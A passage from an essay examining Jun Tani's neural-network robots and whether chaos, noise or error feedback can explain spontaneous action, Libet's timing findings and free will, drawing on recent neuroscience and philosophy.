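It computes μ and σ in two ways. The first is a forecast based only on the network's previous state. The second is an estimate that also takes account of the errors in its predictions. Training then tries to minimise

prediction error + w × (gap between forecast and estimate).

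Only the second term trains the forecast, so the number w, which Ahmadi and Tani call the meta-prior, determines how much training the forecast gets. If w is high, the forecast has to match the estimate closely, so the network learns to generate its training sequences with little help and develops deterministic chaos. If w is low, the forecast gets little training and the network behaves like a random process.

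Ahmadi and Tani tested this on sequences that repeated three steps: a 1, then a 0, then either a 1 (70% of the time) or a 0. With w at 0.1, the network could reproduce a whole 24-step training sequence from its beginning. With w at 0.01, it went wrong at the eighth step of the same sequence. At 0.0001, it got even the two fixed steps wrong. But networks with intermediate values of w captured the probabilities best. The chaotic networks reproduced particular sequences well but were less good at learning the pattern behind them.

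This considerably weakens the argument from two jobs, because a single network can repeat a sequence or vary it, and can use chance to do so. The result doesn't establish what happens in brains, since Ahmadi and Tani state that "our network is not a model of the brain".

In 2020, Tani and White still attributed the robots' unpredictability to chaos, but the group's newer models don't need it. In *Modeling autonomous shifts between focus state and mind-wandering* (Oyama, Matsumoto and Tani, 2025), a PV-RNN learned four repeating patterns that followed one another at random. The researchers then showed it just one of them. With w at 0.01, the network followed that pattern, which they compared to focused attention. With w at 100, it drifted through the other patterns it had learned, which they compared to a wandering mind.

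The network changed w by itself, according to its average error over the last 300 steps. While it was focused, the error fell, and a low error made it likely to start wandering. Wandering raised the error, which made it likely to refocus. At each step, the program computed the probability of a switch and drew a random number to decide. A setting called temperature determined how much chance mattered. If the network is focused and its error is 0.20, slightly above the threshold of 0.15 for wandering, the probability of a switch is under 1% per step at the temperature of 0.01 that Oyama and colleagues mainly used. At 0.5, it is about 47%, so the error has little effect.

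At low temperatures, then, most of the timing comes from the feedback between error and attention. This feedback is a third possible source of spontaneous change, alongside chaos and noise. In some ways it is the most interesting of the three, because the network changes its behavior for a reason related to how well it is performing.

Idei, Tani and colleagues had used the same parameter, w, in a model of how the brain regulates the body, where a low w also produced focus and a high w produced wandering. According to Oyama and colleagues, the switch to wandering in that model came from resetting w. Idei, Tani, Ogata and Yamashita studied autonomous switching between goal-directed and sensory-focused modes in *Future shapes present* (2025), again with a probabilistic network. The most recent work Tani lists includes a 2026 study with Tinker and Doya on robots that learn actions and language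 through curiosity, which would at least give a robot a reason to try one action before another.

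## Does Tani's account explain Libet's delay, and does it leave any free will?

Chaos, noise or a feedback loop could each set off an action without a command, but none of them explains why people seem to notice their own decisions late. The American neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet reported this delay in 1983. He asked people to watch a spot circle a clock face and make a small hand movement whenever they felt like it. After each movement, they said where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on their scalps recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that comes before self-initiated movements.

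People timed their urge to move at about 200 milliseconds (ms) before the movement. The readiness potential began earlier. The figure usually quoted for spontaneous actions is about 550 ms before the movement. Frith and Haggard (2018), in *Volition and the Brain*, give an average of 635 ms, with a range of 225 to 1,200 ms, and note that the build-up started sooner when people had planned the movement. Libet concluded that the brain initiates voluntary acts unconsciously, but he didn't give up on free will. As *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* (2025) recounts, he thought people could consciously veto the movement.

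In 2008, Chun Siong Soon, John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues used a brain scanner to find an earlier signal in people choosing freely between a left and a right button. According to Balaguer (2019), in *Free Will, Determinism, and Epiphenomenalism*, brain activity 7 to 10 seconds before the conscious decision predicted which button they would press. The predictions were right only about 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing, so the early activity looks more like a bias than a settled choice. Tani's networks could produce such a bias. The chaos in his block-moving robot was so weak that an observer with only rough measurements could predict its move with better than even odds well before it happened.

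Tani put the delay between the readiness potential and awareness at around 500 ms, but Libet's usual figures give 350 ms, and Frith and Haggard's average gives 435 ms. Libet's earlier work on sensation does include a 500 ms figure. *Decoding time from space* (2026) describes his finding that electrical stimulation of the brain's touch area had to last at least that long before people felt anything. Tani's explanation contains no timings, so the discrepancy doesn't refute it, but the explanation also doesn't predict how long the delay should be.

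### From fluctuation to awareness

Tani's explanation has five steps:

1. Activity in the supplementary motor area, a region involved in preparing movements, drifts slowly because of chaos in the cortex.
2. The activity surges past a threshold and travels down to the parietal cortex as an intention to move.
3. The parietal cortex is dealing with what the body currently senses, which doesn't match what the new intention predicts.
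4. The prediction error travels back up and changes the intention so as to reduce the mismatch.
5. While the intention is changing, it becomes conscious.

At a 2017 symposium on the philosopher Henri Bergson, Tani illustrated the fourth step with someone who reaches for a white rice cake, feels warm fur and lets go of what turns out to be a mouse. The error changes the person's intention from grasping to avoiding. Tani calls this postdiction because the person revises their view of what they were doing based on what happened next.

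Nothing external, such as a mouse, surprised Libet's participants. Tani proposes that the mismatch came from their own bodies, which can't immediately produce the pattern that the higher levels predict. For example, a finger still at rest doesn't match the prediction of a moving finger. This would explain why people feel the urge shortly before they move rather than afterwards.

It also creates a difficulty, because Tani says that some mismatch is always present in a changeable and noisy world. If any mismatch were enough to make an action conscious, every action would be conscious, including the hammering that his carpenter does without thinking. Tani suggests later in the talk that an error reaches awareness more strongly when the slow upper levels amplify it, which makes awareness a matter of degree. But a flick of the finger is about as routine as a hammer blow, and he doesn't explain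 why its error should be amplified more.

### Two robots that disagree

Tani connected this explanation to an experiment he published with Shingo Murata and colleagues in 2017. A robot learned to move its arm left or right with equal probability while predicting the arm movement of a second robot, which also moved left or right equally often. When the second robot moved differently from the prediction, error regression changed the first robot's intention, and it immediately followed its partner. A conventional network that only mapped sensations to movements couldn't make this correction.

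The experiment illustrates the third and fourth steps, since the robot corrected a spontaneous intention that conflicted with what it perceived. It differs from Libet's experiment because the conflict came from another robot, whereas Libet's participants acted alone, and because nobody had a way to measure awareness in the robot. The correction would work the same way without awareness. Tani's fifth step is therefore an addition to the mechanism, and he presents it as speculation.

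A closer test would use a robot that starts its own movements with no partner. The researchers could measure when its slow activity begins to rise, when that activity crosses the threshold and when the returning error peaks. If the peak regularly fell between the threshold and the movement, Tani would at least have a candidate for the moment people report.

### A slope made by averaging

Aaron Schurger and two colleagues proposed in 2012 that the readiness potential may not mark an early decision at all. In their model, activity x builds up until it reaches a threshold and triggers the movement. Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, set out the rule, which in simplified form is

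change in x = I + noise − k × x.

The term I is a constant input representing the experimenter's request to move at some point, and k sets how fast the activity x leaks away. Suppose I is 1 and k is 0.5. Without noise, x would level off at 2, where the leak cancels the input. If the threshold is 3, the person moves only when random fluctuations raise x to that level.

Researchers usually obtain the readiness potential by lining up many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging the signal that came before it. If we did the same with a river, averaging its water levels over the week before each flood, the average would rise smoothly towards the flood. But nothing need have happened when the rise began to make a flood inevitable. On many other occasions the river rose just as far and fell again.

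Tani and Schurger both describe slow fluctuations that lead to action once they cross a threshold, so in both accounts the build-up can begin before there is any intention to be aware of. This makes Tani's last two steps less necessary, because if the climb to the threshold takes up most of the 350 ms, only a short delay is left for the returning error to explain.

Tani and Schurger disagree about whether the fluctuations come from chaos or chance, and the recordings don't show which is right. Bogler and colleagues point out that the evidence for random fluctuations is only indirect, and that a model with no randomness during the build-up fits the data about as well. Schurger moved somewhat closer to Tani in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time* (2018), where he argued that the noise feeding the build-up is autocorrelated, meaning that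 each value resembles the ones just before it. The slow units in Tani's networks also change gradually, so their activity and this noise could look much the same on a scalp recording.

Bogler and colleagues add that the constant push contributes more to the build-up than the noise does. Without the push, and with everything else unchanged, the model takes implausibly long to act. So even in this model, Libet's participants move largely because they agreed to. *The performance of mind* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the experiment itself, arguing that the participants had already consciously decided to move and only their awareness of the exact moment came late.

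### Avalanches in a crayfish

Tani had very little data for his comparison of a robot to a sand pile. Kagaya, Kubota and Nakajima (2022), in *Self-organized criticality for dendritic readiness potential*, made the same comparison in crayfish with much better data. They recorded from inside single brain cells while the animals were free to start and stop walking on a floating ball. One of these cells becomes active before the animal starts walking by itself, and this activity resembles the human readiness potential. They counted 4,427 bursts of input to this cell while the animal rested in the dark.

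The sizes and durations of the bursts followed power laws. Kagaya and colleagues then applied a stricter test. Near a critical point, the exponents of the two power laws should together predict how fast a burst's size grows with its duration. The cell passed, as did 49 of the 76 cells they tested this way. A simulated sand pile also produced a build-up resembling the readiness potential. Schurger's 2012 model failed the criticality test, so the two explanations of the build-up compete even though both involve a threshold.

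Kagaya and colleagues suggest that an act looks spontaneous when its cause is too small to see, like the single grain that sets off an avalanche. This is close to Tani's view of choice, and they link criticality to self-initiated movement with a measurement that was never made on his robots. However, they allow that the cause could be thermal noise in the nervous system, so their explanation doesn't require chaos. It also covers how a crayfish starts walking but not whether the animal is aware that it is about to walk, and Tani's last step has to explain awareness.

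Some related evidence comes from people. Yellin, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive proximity to criticality underlies amplification of ultra-slow fluctuations during free recall*, found that moving a simple recurrent network slightly closer to a critical point amplified its slowest fluctuations. The result closely matched recordings from inside the visual cortex of people freely recalling images. This activity is also self-generated, although the task required no movement.

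### Asking people before they move

Libet's participants reported their urge after they had moved, and the movement may have influenced the report. Several recent experiments instead interrupt people before they move. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, asked 24 people to press a key whenever they liked after about three seconds. On roughly half the trials, a tone signalled them to hold still, and they then said whether they had been preparing to move.

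Some earlier experiments of this kind had found a readiness potential only when people answered "yes". Gavenas and colleagues suspected that these results included trials in which it was already too late for the person to stop. When they separated out the trials in which people pressed the key despite the tone, activity before the tone was about the same for "yes" and "no". Of the models they compared, a version of Schurger's fit best. In that version, the answer depends on whether activity rises or falls just after the tone.

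This result suggests that people judge what they were intending partly from what happens afterwards, a form of postdiction, which supports one part of Tani's theory. But it counts against another part, because the model requires only the later activity, not a conflict between intention and body.

Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026), in *Action fluency and conscious intention*, got a different result with a more natural task. Across two experiments, 51 participants typed as many words as they could from a category such as animals. Random tones interrupted them between words, and they said whether they had been about to type the next one. Huang and colleagues estimated that conscious intentions appeared more than a second before the typing began. A signal resembling the readiness potential was also stronger when participants said they had been about to type.

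A finger lagging behind its instructions does not easily explain an intention that is conscious a full second before the action. Tani could reply that the conflict may arise at a higher level, for instance while someone is searching their memory for a word. Participants in the two experiments also report different things. A typist who has just thought of "giraffe" has a definite plan to report, whereas someone waiting to press a key has only a vague readiness. Tani's explanation might fit the key press but not the typing.

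Shum, Galang and Brass (2025), in *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action*, came closer to testing the role of the body, though they had a different theory in mind. Before Libet's task, 78 people held a hand and forearm in water at 10 °C for 20 seconds to numb them. They reported that their intention came 76 ms before the key press when the acting hand was cold, and 77 ms before when it was warm. If awareness depends on a mismatch with sensation from the hand, numbing the hand might have shifted that time. But the numbing was mild, and Shum and colleagues acknowledge that pain may have cancelled its effect. Tani's theory also doesn't specify whether the time should move earlier or later, so the result is only weak evidence against it.

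### "Only a phenomenon"

At the Bergson symposium, Tani raised an objection to his own theory. A choice that comes from chaos still has causes, so many people would say it isn't free. He replied that an outside experimenter can observe the chaos in the chooser's head, but the chooser can't. To the chooser, the intention appears suddenly and without a cause, and Tani thinks this is what makes it free will for them. He concluded that free will doesn't exist for objective science and is only a phenomenon, meaning something that appears in experience.

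This conclusion implies that chaos could at most make a robot's choices seem free to the robot, and only if it has experiences.

The French biologist Henri Atlan holds a similar view. According to Feltz, Missal and Sims's *Free Will, Causality, and Neuroscience* (2020), he thinks we can't predict human behaviour only because our knowledge is limited. He calls free will a "necessary illusion", because we have to act as though our decisions made a difference. He also allows for another kind of freedom, in which we make what determines us our own. Tani's talk doesn't describe this kind of freedom. In his account, the chooser is free, as far as they can tell, because they don't know what moved them.

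Ignorance of causes seems a poor basis for freedom. Someone who opens a window because of a hypnotic suggestion may have no idea why they are doing it, and we don't consider them especially free. Balaguer lists findings that people often don't know why they act, and invent reasons afterwards, among scientists' evidence against free will, while Tani treats much the same ignorance as the source of free will.

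Tani could answer that he is explaining why choices feel free, and that he has already denied that they are. The theory is more plausible on that reading, and his own experience gives it some support. He has held a robot's hands while it tried to perform movements it had learned, and he sometimes followed and sometimes resisted. When they pulled in different directions, he at times felt strongly that the robot had a free will of its own, even though he knew how its network worked. But he felt the robot's will as a force pushing against him, whereas our own choices feel free because they seem to come from us. An intention that simply popped up without a cause might feel involuntary instead.

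### Control and reasons

Balaguer defends libertarianism, the view that some human decisions are both free and not determined by earlier events. Even he thinks an undetermined choice is free only if the agent also controls it or is its author, because otherwise it is merely random. Another libertarian, Robert Kane, requires that the agent would have been in control whichever way the choice had gone. Kane suggested that chaos might amplify quantum chance in the brain, but there is no quantum chance for Tani's chaos to amplify.

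Compatibilists think that a determined choice can be free, so they wouldn't accept Tani's step from "it has causes" to "it isn't free". Many of them ask whether the choice came from the person's own reasons and would have changed if those reasons had changed. Chaos doesn't make the block-moving robot's choices free by this standard, because they didn't depend on any reasons. Libertarians wouldn't count them as free either, because chaos is deterministic.

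The kind of choice matters too. Balaguer distinguishes "torn decisions", in which someone has strong reasons on both sides, from choices like picking one of ten identical cans of tomato soup. Deciding whether to take a dream job in a city you hate might be a torn decision. The robots' choices between left and right, like the timing of a movement in Libet's experiment, are more like picking a can. Chaos is a good way to make such choices, and it might keep a robot from getting stuck between equal options. But if chaos settled whether you took the job, something outside your reasons would have determined your choice, which is what Balaguer thinks people fear about determinism.

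The gap is more obvious when we consider responsibility. Frith and Haggard note that the law exempts young children because they can't yet deliberate rationally, and may excuse people who act while sleepwalking. In Tani's sequence, the intention starts to drive the body before the person is aware of it. Libet's veto would let them stop in time. Tani's mechanism does revise the intention, but only to reduce prediction error. The robot in Murata's experiment changed direction because its partner had moved the other way. Someone who holds back a punch because it would hurt is responding to the harm it would do, rather than to a failed prediction.

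In a chapter of the book edited by Feltz and colleagues, Eddy Nahmias and two colleagues studied what people look for before they credit a robot with free will. They suspected that consciousness matters because a free agent has to care about its choices, and caring requires emotion. Their survey tentatively supported this. It measured only people's beliefs about robots, but it points to the same gap as the enactive objection.

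### Robots that behave badly

Chella (2023), in *Artificial consciousness*, reports Tani's view that a robot with this sort of free will could behave well or badly, but might also learn moral values and then produce good actions and inhibit bad ones. The robot would use these values to select among options generated by chaos. William James proposed a similar two-stage theory in the nineteenth century. It is a better theory of free will than chaos alone because the selection can respond to reasons.

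It also places most of the freedom in the values rather than in the chaos, and Tani's experiments reveal little about values. Judging by their titles, his recent talks don't fill this gap. The talks listed in OIST's *Recent Presentations*, from 2019 to May 2026, are mostly about prediction, planning, language and the free energy principle, and no title mentions free will.

Predicting a teacher's behaviour might not be enough for a robot to learn values. The robot could learn that its teacher never knocks over another robot's blocks, and copy this as faithfully as it copied the assistant's coin tosses. To show that it had learned a value, it would have to avoid a harmful action in a situation the teacher had never demonstrated, and avoid it because of the harm.
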